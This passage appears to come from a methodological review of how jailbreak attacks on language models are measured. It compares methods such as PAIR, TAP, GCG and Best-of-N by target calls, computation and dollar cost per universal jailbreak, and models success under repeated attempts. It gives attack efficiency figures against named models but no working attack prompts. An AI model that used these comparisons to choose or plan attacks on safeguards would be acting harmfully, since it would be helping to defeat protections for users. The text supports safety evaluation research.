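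Some of these differences are more reliable than others. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP's early lead over Best-of-N is 34 requests out of 200, while Best-of-N's final lead is only 9. He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times and found that the general shapes of the curves were stable, but they warn against reading much into small gaps at one budget. Resampling also doesn't show how much the results would change if someone reran the attacks. That change could be several percentage points, since Best-of-N doesn't use an attacker model, yet its HarmBench success rate against the smaller gpt-oss is 92.0% in the results for one attacker model and 85.5% in the results for the other.

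Averaging over target models hides larger differences than those between budgets. At 100 calls on HarmBench, Best-of-N beats TAP 92.0% to 58.0% on the smaller gpt-oss but loses to it 54.5% to 85.0% on GPT-4o. COCO keeps dimensions separate because a user knows the dimension in advance. A red-teamer also knows which model is under attack, which is a reason to plot separate curves for each target model.

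The left-hand part of each curve may understate what the methods can do with few calls, a caveat that Tušar and colleagues raised for COCO. In this comparison, He and colleagues configured the methods for 100 calls and read the results for smaller budgets off the same runs. PAIR ran as a single chain of up to 100 revisions, and Rainbow Teaming first filled an archive with 64 cells. Someone with only five calls would probably set these methods up differently.

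Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found another reversal on a smaller scale. They tested DeepInception and a rewriting attack on 50 requests to Vicuna. DeepInception scored 32% with one response per request, and rewriting scored 64% with up to 25 responses. When they allowed each method at most five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting scored 16%.

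The budget is not the only possible cause of this large swing. Nguyen and colleagues cut rewriting from 25 responses to five by running one search instead of five in parallel, which also gave it fewer starting points. They didn't repeat the experiment to see how much the rates vary. The new limit also wasn't fully equal, because the rewriting attack uses the target model to rewrite prompts and check for refusals, and Fair-ASR's rule would count those responses as target calls too.

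### Simple methods and the price of saving target calls

Simple methods do surprisingly well in Fair-ASR. Best-of-N averages 81.3% on HarmBench at 100 calls, more than any model-driven method except ReNeLLM (98.7%), and makes no attacker calls. CodeAttack averages 90.7% with eight templates, and CipherChat 88.5% with five. A single CodeAttack template succeeds on 62% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B on the first call, and neither PAIR nor Best-of-N catches up within ten calls. DeepInception also has eight templates but averages only 24.1%.

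These results don't carry over to newer models. He et al. ran a second experiment on JailbreakBench with a limit of 20 target calls and a different judge, GPT-4o. CodeAttack succeeded on 33% of requests to GPT-5, 11% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Best-of-N succeeded on 7%, 2% and 12%, respectively. TAP did better than both on all three models (50%, 12% and 43%), but beat CodeAttack by only one point on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simple methods probably look so strong in the main experiment partly because its target models are weak against them.

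Methods that need few target calls may make more calls to an attacker model. ReNeLLM, for example, can call its attacker model several times before it sends the target model anything. To measure this, He and colleagues fix a share of requests to break and use the curves to find the smallest target-call budget at which each method reaches it. They then count the attacker calls the method has made on average by that point. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench.

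| Method | Target calls to reach 60% | Average attacker calls | Target calls to reach 90% | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |

No method uses the fewest calls of both kinds. At 60%, none of the four has a rival that uses fewer calls of both kinds. At 90%, that is no longer true of TAP, because Rainbow Teaming reaches the goal with fewer of both.

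The trade-off is smaller in some settings than in others. On Llama-3.1-70B, with HarmBench requests and Mistral as the attacker model, ReNeLLM reached 60% with one target call and 3.83 attacker calls, while PAIR needed seven target calls and 3.79 attacker calls. PAIR saved only 0.04 of an attacker call, so almost anyone would choose ReNeLLM there. The choice on Llama-3.1-8B is harder because it depends on how much computation or money each kind of call takes.

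### Converting the results to ART

COCO's average runtime (ART) is all evaluations divided by the number of successes. Fair-ASR's two measures are enough to calculate it. All the target calls together come to n × ATC, and the successes to n × ASR, so

ART = ATC / ASR.

This gives the following results for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, with ASR as a share of 1 in the division.

| Method | ASR@100 | ATC | ART |
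|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 16.2 | 17.7 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0% | 22.7 | 24.7 |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 27.4 | 28.5 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 28.5 | 35.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | 78.5% | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 77.6 | 263.1 |

Best-of-N has a higher success rate than TAP at 100 calls, but TAP has a much lower ART, at 17.7 calls per success against 28.5. Best-of-N succeeded on 192 requests, which took about 24 calls each on average, and failed on 8. TAP succeeded on 183, which took about 8 calls each, and failed on 17. Best-of-N is the better choice for breaking as many requests as possible within 100 calls per request. TAP would produce more successes when the total number of calls is limited and there are plenty of requests to try.

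For the other four target models on HarmBench, the two measures rank TAP and Best-of-N the same way. TAP has the higher success rate and the lower ART on Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, and Best-of-N does on both sizes of gpt-oss.

ART also depends heavily on the limit on calls, which was 100 per request. More than half of TAP's calls on Llama-3.1-8B (1,700 of about 3,240) went on the 17 requests that it never broke. If He and colleagues had stopped every run after five calls, TAP's ART could not have exceeded 5 / 0.605, or about 8.3 calls. A red-teamer who restarted TAP after every five calls might still need more than 8.3 calls on average to break some of these requests, because those that TAP hasn't broken after five calls are probably harder than the rest. COCO's restart model assumes that they are no harder.

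These ARTs are safer to read as the number of calls per success on this set of requests with this limit, because that reading requires no assumption about restarts. ART is undefined when a method has no successes. Rainbow Teaming failed on all 200 HarmBench requests to the larger gpt-oss, so it has no ART there, although it succeeded on 47% of the JailbreakBench requests to the same model.

The conversion also requires every failure to count as 100 calls. All the main HarmBench results are compatible with this, but a few of the supplementary ones are not. With Mistral as its attacker model, TAP has a success rate of 71% against GPT-4o on JailbreakBench and an ATC of 18.1. That ATC is impossible under the definition, because the 29% of attacks that failed would alone bring the average to 29. Perhaps some searches ended before they had used all their calls. ARTs calculated from those entries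 would be too low.

### Why fixed templates don't fit the restart model

CodeAttack has no ATC in these results because its eighth failure on a request is final. He et al. send each of its eight templates once, and at temperature 0, sending the same prompt again should produce the same response. On Llama-3.1-8B, CodeAttack breaks 95.5% of the HarmBench requests within 8 calls, and its curve then stays flat, even with a budget of 8,000 calls.

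The anytime profile can handle the 4.5% of requests that CodeAttack never breaks, because they remain in the denominator, but ART can't. CodeAttack's calls per success can be at most 8 / 0.955, or about 8.4, but this can't be an expected runtime, because COCO's restart model requires every restart to have some chance of success, and for nine of the 200 requests the chance is zero. An optimiser in COCO can restart from a new random point, but restarting a finite list of templates only repeats the same attempts.

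This is partly because the target model was run at temperature 0. Commercial chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on a later attempt. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which used temperature 0.8, DeepInception's rise from 32% to 66% came from asking for five responses to each prompt instead of one.

They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, 100 times each. None of these requests had succeeded on a single attempt in their main experiment. After 100 attempts, a language-model judge rated 50% of the requests as successes, and an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. A fixed template can therefore fit the restart model if the target model's responses vary and each request has a non-zero chance of success. This result also shows why a comparison needs a baseline that sends the unmodified request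 as many times as the attack calls the target model.

### An attack designed after the results were in

He and colleagues used what they learned to build a new attack, ReCode, which they say is efficient in both target and attacker calls. It makes one attacker call for every target call. With a limit of 20 target calls, it succeeded on 85% of the JailbreakBench requests to GPT-5, using 7.19 calls per request on average. Its average success rate across GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 70.3%, about twice that of ReNeLLM or TAP.

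The people who designed the protocol also designed ReCode, the winning entry. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and equal budgets are reasonable whoever asks for them. But ReCode had an advantage over the older methods, because its designers had already seen which methods did well and they tested it on JailbreakBench, one of the two request sets behind those findings. COCO's rule that researchers report roughly how many settings they tried would be useful here. A version of ReCode with one component removed did better than the full method on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57% against 46%), which suggests that the best design depends on the target model. A test on new requests, run by people with no entry of their own, would be more convincing.

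### Other ways to equalise a comparison

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, use language-model agents to turn published papers into working attack code. They reproduced 30 attacks and ran them on ten target models with the same requests and the same judge. But each attack kept the settings from its own paper, so one method may have had many more attempts than another.

Their reproductions hint that this matters. One attack reached 88% in their version, compared with 68% in the original paper, and Fang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to stronger retries. They also found that on GPT-5.1, methods that draw many candidate prompts beat methods that learn from the target model's responses (50.9% to 26.8%), while on GPT-4 the order was reversed (45.0% to 71.5%). They suggest that feedback helps more when a model's refusals are informative. That's plausible, and the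 settings were the same for both target models, so unequal budgets alone can't explain the reversal. But the ASR-budget curves show that the order of two methods on a given model can depend on the budget at which each one stops.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and equalises how much each method uses the attacker model. Its own method asks that model for many prompts at once instead of refining a few. One comparison gave it, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo the same attacker model and number of attacker queries. *Jailbreak-Zero*'s method succeeded on 98.0% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, against 91.0% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 56.5% for PAIR. Another comparison matched the number of tokens instead, with each output token counted as three, and AutoDAN-Turbo fell to 86.5% and PAIR to 39.0%. Changing the unit therefore widened the gap between those two from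 34.5 to 47.5 points.

Neither comparison fixes the number of target calls, and Jailbreak-Zero would be hard to place in Fair-ASR. In its standard set-up, the attacker model writes 1,000 prompts per request. Hu and colleagues try each prompt five times on each of two smaller stand-in models and send only the best 30 to the target model. Fair-ASR would count at most 30 target calls, but none of the 10,000 responses from the stand-in models. Moving the search to another model is a legitimate way to save target calls, but counting only target and attacker calls would leave out most of the work.

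### What developers report

AI companies publish *system cards*, documents that describe a model's tests and known risks. Some from 2026 give success rates at different numbers of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by spring 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. Google had published no prompt-injection evaluation for Gemini 3, and Meta's one evaluation didn't show repeated attempts.

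Attack success rates can vary greatly with the number of attempts allowed. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. With extra safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

Even two or three points on the curve are useful, because the first point predicts the others poorly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for that model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be about 38% at 10 attempts, close to the reported rate, but more than 99% at 100.

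## Counting computation and money instead of calls

Attempts and target calls are easy to count, but one call may use far more computation than another. COCO has a milder version of this problem, because it counts function evaluations and leaves out the computation an optimiser does between them. Hansen and colleagues prefer counting evaluations to measuring processor time, which also depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine.

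For COCO's separate timing experiment, Hansen and colleagues ask researchers to report the time per function evaluation for each dimension, along with the language, compiler and hardware. A user can then estimate the time that a real problem would take:

total time = runtime × (time per evaluation + optimiser's own time per evaluation).

Suppose optimiser A needs 1,000 evaluations and adds 5 milliseconds of its own computation to each, while B needs 2,000 and adds 0.1 milliseconds. If an evaluation takes 1 millisecond, A finishes in 6 seconds and B in 2.2. If an evaluation takes a minute, A is twice as fast.

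Counting the optimiser's own computation often makes little difference. In *Refined CMA-ES for CEC 2026 Bound-Constrained Single-Objective Optimization* (2026), 10,000 evaluations in 30 dimensions took 3.32 seconds by themselves and 3.66 seconds as part of a full optimisation run. It matters more for optimisers that repeatedly fit a statistical model to their results. *EXPObench* (2021) compared several of these at evaluation times from 0.12 milliseconds to 36 hours. Random search did best when evaluations were quick, while Bayesian optimisation, which does a lot of computing to choose each point, did best when there was time for only a few evaluations.

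In red-teaming, the attack's own computation can easily exceed the target model's. The attacker model may be as large as the target model, and a gradient-based attack may test over a hundred candidate strings for every response it requests. Calls to different attacker models also aren't interchangeable. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) tested over 600 attacker-target pairings and found that success rises with the attacker model's capability. Target calls also vary in computation, since a short refusal takes less than a long answer. COCO's correction could still work, but it would need all these quantities, which a count of target calls doesn't include.

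### What one step of an attack uses

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put different attacks on one scale by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. They use a standard approximation for running a language model once over a text:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × L,

where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 250 tokens therefore uses about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs.

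They tested three attacks. JailBroken picks one of eight fixed templates at random at each step, PAIR adds an attacker model (Qwen2.5-7B), and GCG uses the target model's gradients. Writing M for the target model, J for the judge and A for the attacker model, the costs per step are:

- JailBroken: 2 N_M L_response + 2 N_J L_judge
- PAIR: the same, plus 2 N_A L_attacker
- GCG: the same as JailBroken, plus 131 × 2 N_M L_string

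The factor of 131 is the sum of 128 candidate strings and a gradient calculation that counts as three more. L_string is the combined length of the harmful request and the string that GCG is adjusting.

Ehghaghi and colleagues give typical lengths of 180 to 320 tokens for a response, about 2,000 for the judge's input and about 100 for GCG's string. At these lengths, with a target model and a judge of 8 billion parameters each, judging a response takes about eight times as much computation as writing it, and GCG's search takes about 52 times as much as writing the response. A GCG step takes nearly seven times as much computation as a JailBroken step, although both count as one query.

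The judge therefore accounts for most of JailBroken's cost. An attacker might not pay for a judge, since someone trying templates by hand can see whether a response is useful.

The absolute figures don't match the formulas. Reading 1,800 tokens should take the judge about 29 TFLOPs, yet JailBroken's reported total on the smallest target model is only 8.2 TFLOPs. The totals would fit if the true token counts were about a quarter of the stated lengths, which may be in characters rather than tokens. An error like that would affect all three attacks about equally, so the ratios between them are more reliable than the totals.

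### Risk-compute curves

A *risk-compute curve* plots the share of requests that an attack breaks against the average computation it uses per request. Each point corresponds to a limit on the number of steps. An attack takes no more steps on a request after breaking it, so the horizontal axis is the previous section's average target calls (ATC) with each step weighted by its computation.

Suppose an attack uses 10 TFLOPs per step and is run on ten requests with a limit of four steps each. Two requests break on the first step, one on the second and two on the fourth, and five never break. The attack has used 32 steps, so the curve reaches 50% at an average of 32 TFLOPs per request. COCO's anytime profile would instead reach 50% at 40 TFLOPs, because the fifth success took four steps. Dividing the average of 32 TFLOPs by the 50% success rate gives COCO's average runtime (ART) in units of computation,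 64 TFLOPs per success.

Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve by the amount of computation at which it first reaches 50% risk. This is a fixed-target measurement, but the target is a share of the whole request set, whereas COCO sets a target quality for each problem separately.

The experiments applied the method to ten open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. Each attack had at most 10 queries per request, and every configuration ran with 10 random seeds. One of the ten models served only to test whether GCG strings optimised on another model would transfer.

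Four of the models are Tulu3-8B at successive stages of training: the base model, supervised fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), training on preferences between answers (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR). The table gives the HarmBench results for these and for Qwen3-4B. Each cell shows the success rate at 10 steps, then the TFLOPs needed to reach 50% risk.

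| Target model | PAIR | JailBroken | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 base | 100%, 11.2 | 100%, 9.2 | 100%, 59.3 |
| Tulu3 SFT | 42%, ∞ | 50%, 52.4 | 31%, ∞ |
| Tulu3 DPO | 75%, 79.9 | 67%, 40.9 | 52%, 521.2 |
| Tulu3 RLVR | 79%, 72.4 | 90%, 25.7 | 54%, 503.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98%, 31.3 | 86%, 21.2 | 36%, ∞ |

On the DPO version, PAIR has the higher success rate (75% against 67%), but JailBroken reaches 50% risk with about half the computation. This reversal isn't very reliable, because the JailbreakBench results show the same gap in computation but nearly equal success rates (74% and 73%). The reversal on Qwen3-4B is more reliable, because on both request sets PAIR's success rate is 12 or 13 points higher while JailBroken needs about a third less computation.

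The change of unit probably doesn't fully explain the reversal on the DPO version. On the base model, the two attacks reach 50% with 11.2 and 9.2 TFLOPs, which suggests that a PAIR step uses only slightly more computation than a JailBroken step. That difference is too small to explain a factor of two, so JailBroken presumably reached 50% in fewer calls as well, and a plot of success against calls would then also have shown the curves crossing. The unit matters more for GCG, which matches the other attacks' 100% success rate on the base model but uses 6.4 times as much computation as JailBroken.

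### What infinity means here

An entry of ∞ means that the attack ran out of steps before breaking half of the requests, though it might have succeeded with more steps. It would be more informative to report the computation used as a lower bound.

The 10-step limit is especially tight for GCG, which tests 1,280 candidate strings here, 0.5% of the 256,000 queries in its usual settings. Its infinite entries for Tulu3 SFT and Qwen3-4B are therefore weak evidence of how well those models would resist a full GCG run. JailBroken's finite entry for SFT could easily have been infinite too, because its success rate only just reached the threshold.

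Ehghaghi and colleagues add a second measure, *average efficiency*, based on the area under the risk-compute curve. It can distinguish between attacks that both miss the threshold. On Tulu3 SFT, it is seven times as high for PAIR as for GCG. The printed formula divides the area by the total computation, which gives an average risk, but the reported values are in risk per TFLOP, so reproducing them apparently requires dividing by computation a second time.

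Computation also rises with the size of the target model, even if the larger model is no harder to attack. GCG's computation to 50% risk grew twentyfold, from 20.0 TFLOPs on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 399.7 on the 7-billion-parameter version. By the formula, each GCG step takes about five times as much computation on the larger model, so the number of steps grew only about fourfold. The larger model does resist GCG better, since the success rate at 10 steps fell from 99% to 73%, but the twentyfold increase overstates the difference. JailBroken's computation grew by a factor of only 2.8, partly because the judge stays the same size.

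### The price of a reusable jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, measures cost in dollars. It tests the July 2026 flagship models of four developers: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

The target value here is much harder to reach than a single harmful response. An attack counts as a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber threats. Each domain has 72 requests, so a single search step involves testing one candidate attack on many requests.

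Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 candidates at random from 67 techniques. They tested each candidate on 8 requests per domain, tested those that passed on 24 others, and ran the full set only on candidates that passed both stages. Passing each stage required success on half of the requests. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for the other two models.

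Their headline costs are $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Each is total spending (roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini) divided by the number of successes, which is COCO's ART measured in dollars. As with ART, the result depends on how early the search abandons failures, and the 8-request screen makes most failures cheap.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also model the expected cost of finding the first. The formula multiplies four quantities:

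cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy.

The price per attempt comes from the tokens used and the developer's price list. The modelled attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, then tests any that pass on 103 requests in total to be confident that they are reliable. The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, because ten variations on one idea are harder to find than ten separate weaknesses.

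As a made-up example, suppose an attempt costs $0.02 and a tenth of candidates survive the screen. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, or $0.35. If one candidate in 50 passes both tests and the redundancy factor is 2, the first jailbreak costs 0.35 × 50 × 2 = $35.

For the domains in which Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks, the modelled costs are $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Modelled cost and average cost per jailbreak can rank the domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at an average of $24 per jailbreak, but cyber has the highest modelled cost of the four domains in which Grok failed. The redundancy factor may explain this difference if many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on one idea.

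### What drives the dollar figures

Screening has the largest effect. Without it, the median modelled cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. The models stay in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the cost estimates.

The model's estimated cost falls as the required success rate rises, whereas in COCO a harder target value can never give a shorter runtime. This happens because the estimate includes the requests needed to confirm the success rate statistically, as well as the search. By the report's sample-size formula, confirming a 60% success rate takes 142 requests, while confirming a 90% rate takes 25. A real attacker might skip most of this confirmation and use whatever works.

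Where the tests found no universal jailbreak, the leaderboard gives a lower bound of $14,200. It relies on the *rule of three*, under which n independent tries with no successes give 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. The bound is more informative than an entry of infinity, but it is identical in all twelve such combinations of model and domain, even though the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. It probably reflects the limit of what the test could detect better than it estimates the figure for any particular model.

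The bound also applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target model's responses, which they say can work better on robust models but cost much more to run. They also had an experienced red-teamer assemble 500 candidates, and 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. The price doesn't include the red-teamer's experience or the work of building the toolkit. According to the announcement, the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices.

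### Calls, operations or dollars

Calls remain the easiest unit to count, which is one reason Fair-ASR sets its budget in calls. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, still uses the chance of a break within one attempt as its main measure of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. But counting calls to the target leaves out any search that a method does on another model, as Jailbreak-Zero does with its stand-ins. In the transfer test by Ehghaghi and colleagues, GCG optimised its attacks on a small open-weight model and then succeeded on 15% of the HarmBench requests against a larger one.

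Counting operations would reveal that work, at least when every model involved has open weights. The developer of a closed model may not disclose its parameter count, the length of any hidden reasoning or the size of the filters around the model. Outsiders can then only guess the FLOPs, and a fivefold error could easily reverse a ranking.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that FLOPs convert into energy, processor time or dollars by a factor that depends on the hardware or contract, so rankings stay the same in any of these units. This holds if the same factor applies to every part of the attack. It may not hold when an attacker runs one model on a private machine and pays a developer's list price for another. FLOPs also don't measure skill, since AutoDAN's Fair-ASR jumped with a different attacker model of similar size.

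Dollars work for closed models and account for long responses, and attackers would probably plan in them. However, if a developer halved its prices, the measured cost of breaking its model would also halve, even with the same safeguards. A model that writes more hidden reasoning before refusing would look more secure if the developer charges for those tokens. Dollar figures from different years are hard to compare unless the researchers also publish the token counts and prices.

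The best unit depends on the purpose. Calls suit a provider deciding how many attempts to allow before suspending an account, and operations suit comparing algorithms on open-weight models. Dollars are most useful for judging whether someone can afford an attack, as long as the prices are current.

### One number or several

A paper could avoid choosing by separately reporting quantities such as target calls, attacker calls, judge calls, tokens for each, and hours of human work. Readers could then apply their own prices. For example, in Fair-ASR's results for breaking 60% of the JailbreakBench requests on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM used 1 target call and 17.5 attacker calls, and PAIR used 13 and 7.1. ReNeLLM is therefore cheaper whenever a target call costs more than about 0.87 times as much as an attacker call, which readers could not work out from a single total.

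However, a vector of resources often doesn't produce a ranking. One method clearly uses less than another only if it uses no more of any resource and less of at least one, which happens less often as a paper lists more resources. COCO's single measure avoids this problem. It also addresses a complaint by Hansen and colleagues that many benchmarks don't show how much better one algorithm is than another. A developer deciding whether a safeguard is good enough will also need some way to combine the resources into one measure.

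Severity ratings show what can go wrong when measures are combined with fixed weights. In a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic scores four things: how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. A powerful technique that takes months to discover can therefore get the same total as a modest one that is already public, though they call for different responses. Anthropic also ends the process at level 0 if the capability gain scores zero, and it lets reviewers raise the final level but not lower it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a similar rating.

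For comparing attack methods, it seems better to publish the vector, along with a total and the prices used to calculate it. Readers can recompute the total when prices change, but they can't recover the number of attacker calls from a dollar figure. Researchers could also give the range of prices over which their ranking holds, as the ReNeLLM example does with one ratio. Human work is the hardest entry to fill in because few people record the hours they spend on templates that fail. Those hours may be most of the cost of rebuilding an attack for a new defence.

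## Harmful requests as unequal test instances

COCO averages over the instances of a function, assuming they all have the same distribution of runtimes. In red-teaming, the obvious substitute for these instances is the list of harmful requests in a benchmark such as HarmBench. But some requests are much harder than others, and an attack might succeed on one at the first call and on another only after ten thousand. Averaging over requests is therefore a problem whether researchers count calls, operations or dollars.

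*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that try again after a failure. Its method, SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk), uses the results of a few attempts to predict the success rate after many. This requires estimating how much the requests differ in difficulty, and that estimate also shows whether the requests could serve as instances in COCO's sense.

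### Repeated attempts on one request

Suppose that each attempt on a request takes one target call and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

chance of success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 1%, the chance is 63% within 100 attempts and 99.996% within 1,000.

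If every request had the same p, this formula would give the whole ASR curve. COCO's average runtime (ART) would be 1/p whatever limit the researchers set on calls, because a share p of all calls would succeed.

### Letting the requests differ

SABER gives each request its own p and assumes that these values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

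p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1),

and its mean is α/(α + β). The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the second exponent by N, so the average is a ratio of two known constants:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, the second ratio is close to N^(−α), which gives SABER's scaling law:

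ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

The parameter α controls how many requests have a success probability close to zero. A small α means that there are many of them, so the unbroken share shrinks slowly. Halving that share takes about 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if α = 1 and 32 times as many if α = 0.2. (In one passage, Feng and colleagues state the reverse, that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly.)

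The slowdown comes from selection, because an attack breaks the easy requests first. The requests that remain are harder on average, although no single request has become harder. Under the Beta model, the average success probability among requests that have survived N attempts is α/(α + β + N).

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, had already explained this pattern. Using earlier Best-of-N results on 159 HarmBench requests, they found that the failure rate on each request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the pooled failure rate often fell only as a power of that number. They proved that the pooled rate follows a power law only if the distribution of p has a particular shape near zero. Llama 3 8B was the exception in their data because the attack succeeded on every request within the permitted attempts, leaving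 no very hard requests to slow the fall in the pooled rate.

### A worked example

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. The average success probability is 0.4/4.4, or about 9.1% per attempt. The table compares a set of requests that all have this probability with a set whose probabilities follow the Beta distribution. The ART columns assume that the attack stops trying a request at the limit.

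| Limit on attempts | ASR, equal requests | ASR, unequal requests | ART, equal requests | ART, unequal requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% | 11 | 18.6 |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% | 11 | 54.1 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89.4% | 11 | 192.9 |

The two sets look identical after one attempt. After 100, the attack has broken nearly all the equal requests but only about 74% of the unequal ones. The approximate formula gives 73.2%, which is accurate enough here. The unequal requests that remain unbroken have an average success probability of 0.4%, down from 9.1% for the full set.

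A calculation that uses only the average p will always err in this direction. By Jensen's inequality, because (1 − p)^N curves upwards, its average over different requests is at least as large as its value at the average p. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) gives the same warning about predicting how often a model will answer questions correctly in k tries.

### What the limit on calls does to ART

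As in Fair-ASR, the area above the ASR curve is the average number of calls per request. If S is the share of requests still unbroken at a limit of T calls, the Beta model gives

average calls = [S × (T + α + β − 1) − (α + β − 1)] / (1 − α).

With a limit of 100 calls per request, S is 0.264, so the success rate is 0.736. The average is 39.8 calls per request, and dividing it by the success rate gives an average runtime (ART) of 54.1 calls. With a limit of 1,000, the average rises to 172.3 calls and the success rate to 0.894, so ART is 192.9 calls.

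ART has more than tripled, but neither the attack nor the target model has changed. Two papers could report values of 54 and 193 for the same method on the same model because one used a higher limit. Both values would be right under their own limits, but neither is a fixed property of the attack.

Under the Beta model, ART approaches (α + β − 1)/(α − 1) as the limit rises if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, ART grows without bound, and for α below 1 it grows roughly in proportion to T^(1−α). Feng and colleagues fitted the model to 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, and α was below 1 in ten of them.

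A real benchmark has a finite number of requests, so if the attack can break all of them, ART eventually levels off at the average of 1/p, which depends mostly on the hardest requests. In a set of 159 requests, one request with a success probability of 1 in 100,000 would add about 630 calls to the average. A set of requests with α below 1 has the heavy tail that Hansen and colleagues warn about.

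### How well SABER predicts

To test the predictions against the true success rates at 1,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests, for three attacks on two target models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. One attack makes random changes to the text, as in Best-of-N. The other two, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1, use models trained to write attacks. Two judges scored the responses.

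They then pretended to have only 100 attempts per request. The version of SABER that did best starts from the observed success rate at n attempts and uses the Beta model only to extend the curve:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

In the worked example, a success rate of 73.6% at 100 attempts would lead to a prediction of 89.5% at 1,000, compared with the exact 89.4%.

Over the 12 combinations, SABER's predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The baseline puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts. A request with no successes in 100 attempts therefore gets a p of zero, and the baseline predicts that it will never break, but many such requests break later. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own classifier as judge, the true success rate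 at 1,000 attempts was 92.6%. The baseline predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%.

SABER's predictions also tend to be too low (nine of the 12 were, the worst by 6 points), so someone using the method to judge whether a model is safe enough should treat its answer as slightly optimistic.

### Why two attacks change places

In the same experiments, ADV-LLM had a higher success rate against GPT-4.1-mini than random text changes on a single attempt, but random text changes overtook it at 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

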